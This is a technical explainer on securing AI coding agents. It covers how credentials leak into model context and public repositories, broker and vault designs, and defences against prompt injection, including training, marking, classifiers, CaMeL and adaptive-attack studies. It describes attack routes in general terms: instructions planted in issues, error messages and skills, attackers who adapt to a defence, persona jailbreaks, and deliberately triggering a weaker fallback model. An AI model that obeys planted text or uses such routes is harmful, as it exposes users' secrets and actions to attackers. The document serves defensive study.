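Removing the unneeded credentials cuts the most paths overall because the agent needs only two of the six for its normal work. But removing a single channel cuts 30 paths, compared with 24 for an input and 20 for a credential, because the channel list is the shortest and each channel is therefore part of more paths. Making all three changes leaves 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 paths.

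The count gives every path the same weight, although some are more likely or more harmful than others. The live payment key and the test database password each account for 20 paths, but losing the payment key would be far worse. Removing only the web-fetching tool would cut the total from 120 to 90 but barely slow an attacker, who could use the terminal instead. Narrowing the GitHub token from every repository to one would leave the count at 120, even though it would have stopped the Invariant Labs attack.

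The count also leaves out private data other than credentials, and damage that needs no outbound channel, such as wiping the test database. It helps the developer find easy ways to remove paths, but they still have to rank the remaining paths by likelihood and damage.

### Signs of a bad inventory

If an agent logs in to a service that isn't in the inventory, it has probably inherited an environment variable or found a stored credential. Sometimes a missing credential comes to light only after someone tightens the settings. Vaughan notes that when Codex removes a variable that a program needs, the program reports a vague authentication failure with no sign that Codex caused it. The failure shows that the task depended on a credential, which may be missing from the inventory.

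A token is often named for one job but has permissions that cover much more. To check, the developer can try using the token outside the agent to open a private repository unrelated to the task. If that works, planted text could get the agent to open that repository too.

Forgotten add-ons and approvals show up as entries that nobody can explain. The diagram server would be one if the developer had installed it for an earlier project. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves the approval for future sessions anywhere in that repository. Anthropic says that Claude Code combines permission lists from different settings files. An old approval can remain in force even after someone writes a stricter list in another file. Old MCP servers may also hold working keys. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static API keys or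 personal access tokens, which can outlast the project that needed them.

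## Keeping secrets out of the model's reach

Many leaks need no attacker. A coding agent constantly copies text from one place to another, and a password can travel with it.

### How a secret escapes during ordinary work

Suppose the developer of the climbing-gym booking service asks the agent why the tests can't connect to the database. The agent opens the .env file to check the database's address, and the harness adds the whole file to the context, including the password. Even if the agent never opens the file, it may run a program that prints the password along with other settings at startup. The harness then sends the password to the model's provider at every later step while it remains in the context.

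Session records help a team investigate an incident, but each one is another place where the password may be stored. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code keeps plain-text transcripts in the home folder for 30 days by default so that users can resume their sessions. Employers may also hold records, since GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes how enterprise customers can collect prompts, responses and tool calls from Copilot.

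The agent may also write the password directly into the code, which can make the failing test pass. If the developer commits that file and pushes it to a public repository, anyone can read the password. Deleting the line later doesn't remove the password from the repository, because Git keeps the earlier version.

### Exposure to the provider and exposure to the public

Exposing a secret in the model's context is usually less urgent than exposing it in a public repository, because the secret has reached one company that the developer has an agreement with instead of being available to everyone. But the exposure can extend well beyond the files the agent opens.

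In July 2026 the pseudonymous researcher cereblab published *What xAI Grok Build CLI actually sends to xAI* (2026), an analysis of network traffic from xAI's coding agent. The tool sent the contents of a .env file to xAI unredacted, according to a passage quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*. It also uploaded entire repositories, with their full history, to xAI's cloud storage. The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026) describes a test on a 12 GB repository of files that the model never read, in which the tool sent about 192 KB to the model and 5.10 GiB to storage. From one captured upload, cereblab recovered a file that the agent had been told not to open. xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code, according to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories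 to xAI’s cloud*.

xAI switched off the uploads from its own servers, and Elon Musk promised to delete the data. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) points out that developers may still need to replace their keys, because deletion can't undo an exposure that has already happened. It was also unclear how customers could verify the deletion. xAI later added a privacy setting, but cereblab tested it and found that it controls what xAI keeps, not what the tool sends.

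Retention terms differ by product, account and model. The table draws on terms from Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft, and on OpenAI's *Admin Setup*. The figure for Copilot chats comes from Hyrax's *Two GitHub Copilot Defaults Your Legal Team Hasn't Seen*, which reported that GitHub would extend retention beyond 28 days on 28 September 2026 unless customers acted.

| Tool | What the vendor keeps by default | Whether it trains models on the data |
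|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 30 days of data, or 5 years for individuals who allow training | Individuals choose; commercial customers' data only if they opt in |
| GitHub Copilot | On business plans, no prompts from the editor; chats on GitHub's website and mobile app for the life of the account | On individual plans, yes, unless the user opts out; on business plans, no |
| Codex with ChatGPT Enterprise | Nothing from the command-line and editor versions; cloud sessions follow the customer's Enterprise policy | No |

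According to Roboin Blog (2026), GitHub says it automatically filters keys, passwords and tokens out of the data, but any such filter can miss some.

The strictest arrangement is zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and responses after answering. Under Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, only approved enterprise customers can get this for Claude Code, and Anthropic may still keep sessions flagged for misuse for up to two years. The most capable models have separate terms. Under *Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts to Claude Fable 5.2 for at least 30 days, though eligible customers can temporarily get zero retention. GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026) turns off any Copilot model that requires retention unless an administrator enables it. OpenAI hopes to avoid such requirements, and its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026)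 describes automated checks that look for misuse across many requests without letting staff read them.

Zero retention shortens the time a provider holds a secret, but the secret still leaves the laptop. Zero retention also doesn't affect the transcript in the developer's home folder.

### How often secrets reach public code

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted about 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). It also reports that public commits grew by 43% and the number of active developers by 33% over the same year. Secrets per developer therefore hardly changed, and secrets per commit fell by about 6% (1.34 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 0.94), so the rise in the total doesn't show that AI made code more likely to leak secrets.

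A more direct comparison puts the leak rate at 3.2% for commits co-authored by Claude Code, against 1.5% for all public commits. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* describes these rates as the share of commits that leak a secret. But 28.65 million secrets divided by about 1.94 billion commits is also 1.5%, so the rates probably count secrets per hundred commits. A commit containing ten keys would then count ten times.

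Either way, the gap doesn't show that Claude Code caused the extra leaks. GitGuardian (2026) acknowledges in its press release that AI tools attract less experienced developers, who may ignore warnings or tell the tool to include a key. The projects may also differ in how much they need API keys, which are necessary for building a chatbot but not for correcting documentation. The gap also narrowed during the year. SC Media reports that the rates for Claude Code and human developers began to converge around September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The annual average is therefore a poor guide to the tools of late 2026. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in alarming figures, though it published several of these caveats.

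GitGuardian also found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. Some of the others may work too, because many passwords and private keys can't be tested automatically. GitGuardian partly blames popular setup guides, which tell users to put the key directly in the file.

### Leaks built into skills

A skill can expose its user's credentials even if the user handles them carefully. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on a marketplace called SkillsMP. They searched the skills' instructions and code for risky handling of credentials and found 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in Claude Code with fake credentials, three times normally and three times with hostile text in the material the skill processed. Three reviewers examined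 the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed problems in 520, or 3.1% of the sample, judging 83 malicious and 437 careless.

The careless skills had 1,371 separate issues:

| Type of leak | Issues |
|---|---|
| Secrets printed in logs, debugging messages or other output | 1,007 |
| Secrets written into code, documentation or configuration files | 249 |
| Secrets passed insecurely, for example as command-line arguments | 110 |
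| Secrets left in temporary files, command histories or caches | 5 |

Developers often print tokens to debug a program, which does little harm on their own screens. But when an agent runs the program, the harness captures the output and adds it to the context. One skill for Google Workspace printed both an access token and a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that can be used to obtain new access tokens.

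Chen and colleagues call 466 of the 520 skills exploitable during normal execution. Most of those put a credential into program output, which exposes it to the provider but doesn't by itself give it to an attacker. Although 237 of the careless skills leaked in at most one of the three normal runs, the reviewers classed them as vulnerable because hostile text could extract the credentials. The 3.1% figure may still be too low for this marketplace, since the code analysis could miss a secret that a program first copied into another variable.

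About 72% of the hard-coding cases showed signs of AI assistance in their commit messages. Without the same figure for skills that don't leak, we can't tell whether AI assistants caused the leaks. The study gives clearer evidence that such leaks are hard to clean up. After developers removed secrets from their repositories, the same secrets remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies made by other people.

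### Defences, from weakest to strongest

The weakest defence is a line in an instruction file telling the agent not to open .env. It takes little effort to add and may prevent some accidents, but the model can still ignore it, either unprompted or because of planted text. The line also has no effect on the harness. Grok Build, for example, uploaded a file that the agent was not supposed to open.

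Ignore files and deny rules are stronger because the harness itself blocks the agent from opening the listed files. The agent then can't inspect settings it may need for debugging, so developers often give it a sample file with the same setting names and fake values. These rules fail when a secret can reach the context another way, since a rule that covers the file-reading tool may not stop a terminal command or the project's own program from printing the same file. Support can also vary within a product. According to GitHub (2026), Copilot's app and command-line version began to apply content exclusions only in September 2026.

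Output redaction deals with some of those other routes. A filter checks the result of each command and replaces anything that looks like a secret before the harness adds the result to the context. Chen and colleagues recommend this for agent frameworks. It works best for keys with a recognisable format, such as a fixed prefix. It may miss an ordinary-looking database password or a key that a program has encoded. A broader filter catches more but also hides harmless strings that the agent needs, such as commit identifiers.

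Filters can also protect stored or published text, though by then the secret has already reached the model. When a user agrees to share a Claude Code transcript, Anthropic removes known key and token patterns but uploads file contents and the rest of the conversation unchanged. GitHub's push protection blocks commits that contain recognisable secrets. GitHub's *Secret scanning on demand for developers and agents* describes a new classifier that looks at how the surrounding code uses a possible secret, so the check no longer depends only on predefined formats.

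With separate development credentials, a password that gets past these filters gives access only to a test database. This requires a second set of accounts and some realistic test data. The separation fails if the test database holds a copy of customers' records, or if someone pastes in a production key during an urgent repair. The production credentials also have to be kept where the agent can't reach them, and they tend to accumulate on developers' machines. GitGuardian found more than ten secrets on 44% of 6,943 machines compromised by a worm called Shai-Hulud, although most of these machines were CI runners.

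For tasks that need access to a real service, a narrowly scoped token permits only certain actions on certain resources, such as reading issues in one repository, and a short-lived token stops working after minutes or hours. Expiry matters because people often don't revoke leaked secrets. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. The team has to work out which permissions each task needs and renew tokens during long jobs, and some services offer only broad permissions. An automated attack can use a stolen token within seconds, before it expires, and a short lifetime achieves little if the refresh token leaks too, as in the Google Workspace skill.

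The strongest of these defences is a broker, a separate program that holds the secret and makes the authenticated request on the agent's behalf. Claude Code on the web uses one for GitHub. According to Anthropic, a proxy handles the login and the user's GitHub credentials never enter the machine where the agent works. Somebody has to maintain the broker's connection to each service. A broker also concentrates many secrets in one place, which makes it a valuable target. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, told users in June 2024 to replace their credentials after detecting unauthorised access to its store of secrets.

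### Testing a credential broker

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues describe a broker called Corvic Security Vault and test it. They work for Corvic, the company that makes it. A request passes through four steps:

1. Someone stores the key in a "connector", a record that also names the web address where the vault may use the key.
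2. The agent's code receives the connector's identifier but not the key.
3. The code makes a request using that connector.
4. Software outside the agent's environment adds the key, provided that the request is going to the connector's address.

Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments from inside the restricted environment where the agent's code runs. They gave each experiment one connector and wrote down the expected result of every check in advance.

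The first check confirmed that the vault could authenticate a request. The code sent GitHub a request for the current user's identity without including a key, and GitHub returned the account's identity. Without this check, an environment with no network access could have passed the others.

They then looked for the key in places where the agent's code might find it. They found no secrets in the 20 environment variables, and none of 12 common credential files existed. The request the code prepared contained no key either, so the vault must have added it afterwards.

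Next, they checked whether the vault would send the key to the wrong place. Three public services that repeat back whatever they receive showed no sign of the key. OpenAI's API rejected a request for lacking authentication even while the GitHub connector was attached. They also tried the internal addresses where programs on Amazon's and Google's clouds can get credentials, and neither replied within six seconds.

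All 16 security checks gave the expected result, but the other connector, for the US economic data service FRED, didn't work. FRED expects the key in the request's web address. The vault put it in a header, a separate part of the request, and FRED refused the request, but no secret leaked. The researchers scored security separately from whether connectors worked, so 16 out of 16 doesn't mean every connection succeeded.

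The results are good evidence that this setup kept the key away from the agent's code under these conditions, but they don't show how the vault handles a determined attacker. The tests did not cover redirects, in which an approved address sends the request on to another one, or a hostile service at an approved address. If such a service repeated the key in an error message, the key could enter the context. A vault also can't protect a key that a user pastes into the chat, so the paper recommends detecting and blocking keys there as well.

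### Credentials that can't leave the machine

A vault usually stores bearer secrets, which work for anyone who obtains them. Ganesan proposes a design called Agent Authenticator, which replaces them with keys that can't leave the hardware. The design adapts passkeys, which let people log in with a private key held on their own device. A passkey normally requires a gesture such as a fingerprint scan at each login, which doesn't suit an agent that works unattended.

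In Ganesan's design, a protected program outside the agent creates a different key for each service and keeps it in the computer's security chip. The developer uses a passkey to sign a mandate that lists the services and actions the agent may use, when the permission expires and which actions need fresh approval. When the agent wants to use a service, the following happens:

1. The harness reads the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't substitute another.
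2. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate. For a high-risk action, it sends a summary to the developer's phone for approval.
3. The authenticator signs a one-time challenge from the service.
4. The service checks the signature and the mandate, then issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key.

A thief who copied that token couldn't use it without the key in the chip. A fake site couldn't reuse a captured signature at the real service either, because the signature includes the address and the one-time challenge.

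Malware on the same laptop might still ask the authenticator to sign something. The authenticator is supposed to refuse any program it didn't launch, but Ganesan acknowledges that this check relies on software and someone with administrator access could defeat it. Users could also approve requests carelessly. Services would need to accept the new credentials, although the design builds on existing login standards and can fall back on a broker with ordinary tokens. Ganesan hasn't built a full version, so the paper's claim that the design would have blocked or contained five past attacks is a reasoned prediction.

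### What a broker can't prevent

A broker protects the key, but the agent can still misuse the access it provides. If the booking service's broker lets the agent issue refunds, it will also authenticate a refund that the agent issues because of planted text. Invariant Labs' attack on the GitHub MCP server similarly misused the agent's access without needing the agent to reveal the GitHub token.

Kenney and colleagues rate each risk by multiplying likelihood by impact, for a maximum of 25. They estimate that the vault cuts the risk of a key leaking through a prompt from 25 to 4, but the risk from a connector with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. These ratings are their judgements, not measurements, but the difference makes sense because a vault doesn't change what the service allows a key to do.

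The team therefore has to narrow the permissions at the service itself. It can also have ordinary code check each request before the broker adds the key. This code could, for example, let the agent read bookings but block refunds, or require a person's approval before anything becomes public. Fixed rules are good at limiting which actions an agent can take and where, but much worse at judging content. A rule that allows comments on a public issue may let through a comment that summarises private code.

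## Making the model and the design resist planted instructions

Developers can make it harder for planted text to steer an agent in two ways. The first is to make the model less likely to follow such text, through training, labels, filters and standing instructions. This can be used with almost any agent, but some attacks will still work. The second is to design the agent so that a model that has read untrusted text no longer chooses which privileged actions to take. This can rule out whole classes of attack, however they are worded, but it makes the agent less flexible, and coding agents need flexibility more than most.

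### Training the model to resist

In an instruction hierarchy, the model learns to give some sources priority over others. Wallace and colleagues proposed the best-known version, which Maloyan and Namiot summarise as three levels. The system prompt (the standing instructions from the vendor or operator) comes first, the user's requests second, and tool results and other outside content last. Trainers build examples in which lower-ranked text contradicts higher-ranked text, such as a web page that tells the model to drop the user's question, and reward answers that follow the higher-ranked one. Other examples contain harmless instructions that fit the user's request, so the model doesn't learn to ignore everything it reads.

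Ranking works best when two texts plainly conflict, but the conflicts a coding agent faces are often less clear. If the developer asks the agent to fix a failing test and an error message recommends a command, running that command looks like a way to fix the test. That may be why error messages had so much influence in Fu and colleagues' experiments despite their low rank.

Two other training methods target planted instructions specifically. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate parts of the input, divided by markers. The harness deletes these markers wherever they appear in outside text, so that an attacker can't forge one, and training teaches the model to ignore instructions in the data part. For each poisoned input, SecAlign shows the model two answers, one that carries out the planted instruction and one that does the user's task, and trains it to prefer the second. Maloyan and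 Namiot report that StruQ keeps the attack success rate below 2% and that SecAlign cuts it from 96% to 2%. Later tests showed that these figures are a poor guide to how well either method resists an attacker who adapts.

Training on attacks requires a steady supply of new ones. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to generate them by attacking its other models, then used it to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again, much as a human tester would, according to The Hacker News (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct injection. OpenAI also reports that its latest models had already scored near the maximum on the common robustness tests, while its previous models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red. A near-perfect score on a standard test is therefore weak evidence of resistance.

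The improvement is also smaller against attacks that come through tools and external content, where coding agents need it most. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for direct injection but higher ones for these attacks.

### Marking and filtering outside text

The harness can also mark untrusted text before the model sees it. Microsoft's Spotlighting puts delimiters around the text, inserts a special character throughout it, or encodes all of it. The system prompt explains the marks and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. This helps the model identify where the untrusted text begins and ends, but the model can still follow instructions inside it.

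Heavy marking also interferes with programming. An agent that edits Python, for example, needs the exact text because indentation changes what a program does. The harness would have to undo the marking, or the model would have to work around it.

A classifier is a separate model, often a small one, that scores a text or a proposed action for signs of an attack. The harness can then remove the text, stop the action or ask the developer. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an input filter protects only the channels where it is installed. A filter on the developer's requests does not check tool results, so it misses instructions planted there. Covering repository files and tool results too requires more checks, each of which can add delay and cost.

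Malicious instructions are hard to spot in coding work because README files are full of commands to run. A classifier strict enough to catch a malicious setup guide would also flag ordinary guides written in the same style. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates someone with a plausible story. Such an attack may contain no phrase a filter could recognise.

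### Security instructions in the prompt

Teams that use a model through its vendor's API can't retrain it, but they control the system prompt. Wu and colleagues' defence, SkillShield, adds a "security skill" to that prompt, a document of up to 10,000 characters that describes threats, their signs and when to refuse. The skill stays in the context for the whole session.

Another model writes the skill in advance. It can read known attacks and extract warning signs, such as a command that deletes files or a path to a password file. It can also study recorded sessions in which an unprotected agent carried out a harmful request, and work out why the agent didn't reject it. Either way, the model adds the lessons to the document in batches until the space is nearly full.

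Wu and colleagues tested the skills on RedCode, a benchmark of harmful coding requests. They used half of the cases to write the skills and the other half to test them on six language models. The table shows the average share of harmful execution requests that succeeded.

| Defence | Skill written from known attacks | Skill written from recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| One skill for all threat classes | 43.6% | 40.1% |
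| One skill for each group of related classes | 36.2% | 35.4% |
| One skill for each class | 14.5% | 10.1% |

Without a defence, the rate was 67.4%. Llama Guard 3, a classifier that checks every request, lowered it to 42.7%, about the same as the broadest skill. The narrow skills did much better because the full text of each dealt with one kind of attack, but a team can use one only if it knows in advance which kind to expect. For a general coding agent, the first row is the relevant one.

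Some of the improvement in that row may not come from better judgement. With the broad skill written from failures, GPT-oss-120B refused only 0.1% of harmful requests, but only 7.4% of the attacks succeeded because the model mostly tried to carry them out and failed. The other five models averaged 46.7%. An agent that fails at harmful tasks might also fail at useful ones. Wu and colleagues found that agents rarely refused ordinary programming tasks on safety grounds (0.14% on average across 731 task descriptions), but they did not measure whether the agents could still complete them.

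The study is also only indirect evidence about prompt injection. RedCode doesn't separate requests by source, and Wu and colleagues make no claim about instructions planted in project files. The skill opens with an instruction to refuse harmful *user* requests. Wu and colleagues also didn't adapt their attacks to the skill. They reworded the requests using fixed jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to break its rules), and protection against harmful commands weakened when the request asked the model to play a persona.

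### What the system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. The figures below come from Anthropic and OpenAI system cards, as reported by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

| Model and setting | Attempts and attacker | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, constrained coding | 200 attempts | 0% without safeguards |
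| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | One attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8, web browser | Rate per attempt | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
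| GPT-6 Sol, indirect injection | Neither given in Cross's summary | 2.87% (100% minus a robustness score of 97.13%) |

The most informative comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, because both faced adaptive coding attacks with the same number of attempts. The newer model's attack success rate was about a fifth of the older one's. But if 0.41% is the rate per attempt, an attacker would succeed 0.82 times on average in 200 attempts.

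Comparisons across cards are much less reliable. Opus 4.6 appears to resist attacks in coding tasks better than the newer Opus 4.8, but this could equally be because Opus 4.8 faced a harder test or because it is a weaker model. The setting also matters more than which model is used. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding task, but most attacks succeeded in a graphical interface, so a coding agent with a built-in browser also needs to be tested in the browser. Safeguards helped greatly in the Opus 4.8 browser test but only moderately in the Opus 4.6 interface test.

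OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection, so by these figures it failed a few hundred times as often against indirect injection. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5.5 covered only tests of known attacks against connectors, the links between a model and outside services. A score against known attacks can't be compared with a rate measured against an attacker who adapts. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol".

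In a finished product, the model that reads the planted text may differ from the one the developer selected. When a safety classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.1, the product can pass it to the older Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes this fallback in its injection tests. On an external injection benchmark, Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model yet. However, paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that every successful attack in the card's tests ran on the fallback model. An attacker might therefore benefit from planting text that triggers the classifier, although the figures don't show that anyone has done this deliberately.

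Anthropic has released Fable 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on prompt injection in the model's card. A team choosing that model should look up its coding result there rather than rely on Fable 5's 0.41%. The same goes for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, since results for one version in a family may not hold for the next. *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, says the company's own benchmark of long office tasks is the only known one to record successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. That would show that the model can be fooled, but PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, and one success is weak evidence of how often a coding agent would fail.

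### Defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but usually against a fixed set of attacks written without the defence in mind.

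Nasr and colleagues instead let the attacker see how the defended system responded and try again. Some attacks used the model's internal calculations to find words that would push it towards the attacker's goal. Others used reinforcement learning, or had a language model propose variations and keep the ones that came closest. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in a contest. The automated attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, and the human attackers beat all of them.

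The twelve defenses included most of the methods described so far, among them Spotlighting, StruQ, a model trained with a version of SecAlign, and four injection classifiers. They did not include TaskTracker or the instruction detector, yet both are among the six systems in a table that Maloyan and Namiot credit to Nasr and colleagues. The table is therefore an unreliable summary of Nasr and colleagues' paper.

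The attackers who succeeded more than 90% of the time had many tries and useful feedback, and some knew more about the model than an outsider would. Their success rate therefore doesn't predict how often a stranger's first attempt will work. The finding matters because it shows that a low rate against fixed attacks isn't evidence that a defence will hold once an attacker has studied it. Attackers have good reason to study a popular coding agent, since anyone can install a copy and practise on it.

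Since then, the large developers have started using adaptive attackers themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red and Anthropic with its adaptive coding tests. Resistance trained into a frontier model now looks much better than the add-on defences did in 2025. Trajectory Labs' 720 unsuccessful attempts against Claude Code's auto mode also support this. The newer tests don't overturn Nasr and colleagues' result, because they used different models and attackers. A developer's automated attacker may also share blind spots with the model it helped to train. SkillShield's tests, published in 2026, still used attacks that nobody had tuned against it.

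### Taking the choice away from the model

Operating systems can mark an area of memory as data, and the processor will then not run anything stored there. The software around a language model can similarly restrict the model's actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six ways to do this. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action.

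One way to apply the principle is to separate a planner from a reader, which Willison proposed in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern. The planner is a model that can call tools but never receives outside text. That text goes to the reader, a second model with no tools. When the planner needs something from a web page, ordinary software passes the page to the reader and stores the answer under a name such as "result 1". The planner can then have the software use "result 1" in a later step without receiving the answer itself.

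An agent can also decide on its sequence of tool calls before it opens anything untrusted, and the harness then blocks any other call. This way, an instruction planted in a bug report can't add a step that opens the .env file.

Planted text can still change the values used in the planned steps. Suppose the plan is to email a file to an address given in a document. An attacker who edits the document can replace the address, and the agent will follow its plan and send the file to the attacker. Preventing this requires tracking where each piece of data came from and where it may go.

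### CaMeL on a debugging task

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines all three ideas. The planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy.

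For example, suppose the developer of the climbing-gym booking service asks the agent to take the error code quoted in issue 42, find the matching lines in the server log, and email them to the colleague whose address appears in the issue. The log contains customers' names.

1. The planner receives the developer's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the issue. It writes a program that fetches the issue, extracts an error code and an email address, searches the log, and sends the matching lines.
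2. The interpreter fetches the issue and labels its text as coming from an outsider.
3. The reader extracts the code and the address. Both values keep the outsider label.
4. The interpreter searches the log. It labels the matching lines as readable only by the team, and also records that an outsider's text influenced the search.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter applies the policy, which says that log lines may go only to people who are allowed to read the log. If the address belongs to a team member, the email goes out. If it doesn't, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the developer.

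An attacker who controls the issue could add an instruction to open .env and post its contents. The reader might be fooled, but it can't open files, and the program contains no such step. Replacing the colleague's address with the attacker's would fail at the fifth step. The attacker could still supply a misleading error code, and the colleague would then receive the wrong lines. The policy allows this because the colleague is permitted to read them.

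The policy matters as much as the separation. If the policy's author had forgotten to restrict the log, the interpreter would have followed its rules and still sent customers' names to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues also acknowledge side channels, in which private data leaks through a program's behaviour. For example, a program that fetched an outside page once for every matching log line would reveal the number of matching lines to whoever runs the page.

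Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that another team led by Debenedetti had released in 2024. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel agency. Its 629 security tests pair those tasks with instructions planted in tool results. The benchmark measures whether the agent finishes the user's task and whether the attacker reaches their goal.

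CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with what the paper calls provable security, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% an undefended system solved. The guarantee is that planted text can't break the policy, however it is worded, as long as the interpreter works correctly. The policy itself could still be wrong, and so could the agent's answers.

### Why coding is a hard case

AgentDojo has no software projects, so CaMeL's 77% is weak evidence about coding agents. A banking agent can usually plan a payment before opening the invoice, because it knows that it needs an amount and an account number. An agent asked to make the tests pass has almost nothing to plan with. It has to run the tests to learn which one fails, read the error to find out which file to open, and read that file to decide what to change. The planner needs to see those results to choose the next step, but seeing them lets planted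 text influence the plan.

Limiting the reader to short answers works for sorting bug reports, but fixing a bug requires code. A reader that has seen hostile text could return code that does harm when the developer runs it. This attack worked in tests by Liu and colleagues.

Labeling is also difficult because most projects contain packages, documentation and contributions from people outside the team. If the interpreter labels everything that these influence as untrusted, nearly every value in a long session will soon carry the label. A strict policy would then stop the agent constantly, while a looser one would require trusting some of the text that the labels were meant to control.

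Provenance also can't separate good advice from bad when both come from the same source. A service like the one in Fu and colleagues' experiments can return a genuine repair step or a harmful one, and both would carry the same label. Telling them apart requires checking what the command would do.

Some parts of a coding job suit these designs. An agent can look up how to call a library through a reader that returns only function names and argument types, with a limit on their length. Updating a dependency or publishing a release follows nearly the same steps every time, so a team can set the plan in advance and let the agent fill in a version number. Open-ended debugging is harder to fit into these designs, and it is much of what developers want an agent for.

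### How far to rely on each

One argument for relying on better models is that the model is the only part of the system that can interpret what the text means. A data-flow policy can stop an agent from emailing a log to a stranger, but it can't detect that a proposed bug fix quietly removes a password check, which a capable model might. Better models also improve every agent that uses them, without requiring developers to write policies, give up tasks or restrict debugging.

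Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people tried to extract a secret by emailing a test installation of OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent. The agent ran on Opus 4.6, with standing instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an email. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. Willison, who has long warned about prompt injection, concludes that the labs' training appears to make these attacks much harder.

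The challenge makes the model look more resistant than it would be in programming in one respect, because an email assistant can follow a blanket rule against running commands it finds in messages, while a coding agent can't apply such a rule to the files it reads. Similar rules did not stop Tenet's fake error reports, although that test did not separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

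The case for design is that an attacker can't get around it by rewording the attack. If an interpreter has no step for opening .env, for example, better wording won't help. Even with a well-trained model, an attacker can keep trying new wordings, and a rare success may be enough to steal a key. OpenAI itself calls making models robust to attack "a hard, open problem". A design rule also keeps working when the vendor replaces the model or a fallback takes over.

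But there is little direct evidence from coding that design-based defences work. CaMeL shows that the approach can preserve most of an agent's usefulness on office, banking and travel-booking tasks, using policies its creators wrote. An ordinary team may not write them as well, and a debugging agent may lose more than one task in twelve.

A coding agent's freedom should depend on how hard its actions are to undo. It can have broad freedom to read bug reports and edit code where its commands can do little damage, and a resistant model is worth paying for there. Publishing a package, changing production data or sending private files outside the company should follow a plan that the team fixed before the agent read anything. In the booking service, the agent could write a fix after reading an outsider's report, while a separate release process accepts only changes that the developer has approved.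 Planted text could then no longer trigger a release by itself, but it could still influence the fix, so the developer has to read the change as if the person who filed the report had written it.

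## Limiting what the tool may run and where it may send data

Three controls still work when the model follows planted instructions. Approval determines whether a proposed action may start. A sandbox limits which files and networks a running action can reach. Outbound control limits where data can go.

### Approval prompts

The simplest control is a prompt that asks the developer before the harness runs a command or edits a file, but it only helps if the developer reads it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from the company's study of testers, who refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only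 about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in an artificial project with nothing of their own at risk, so developers may take more care on their own machines.

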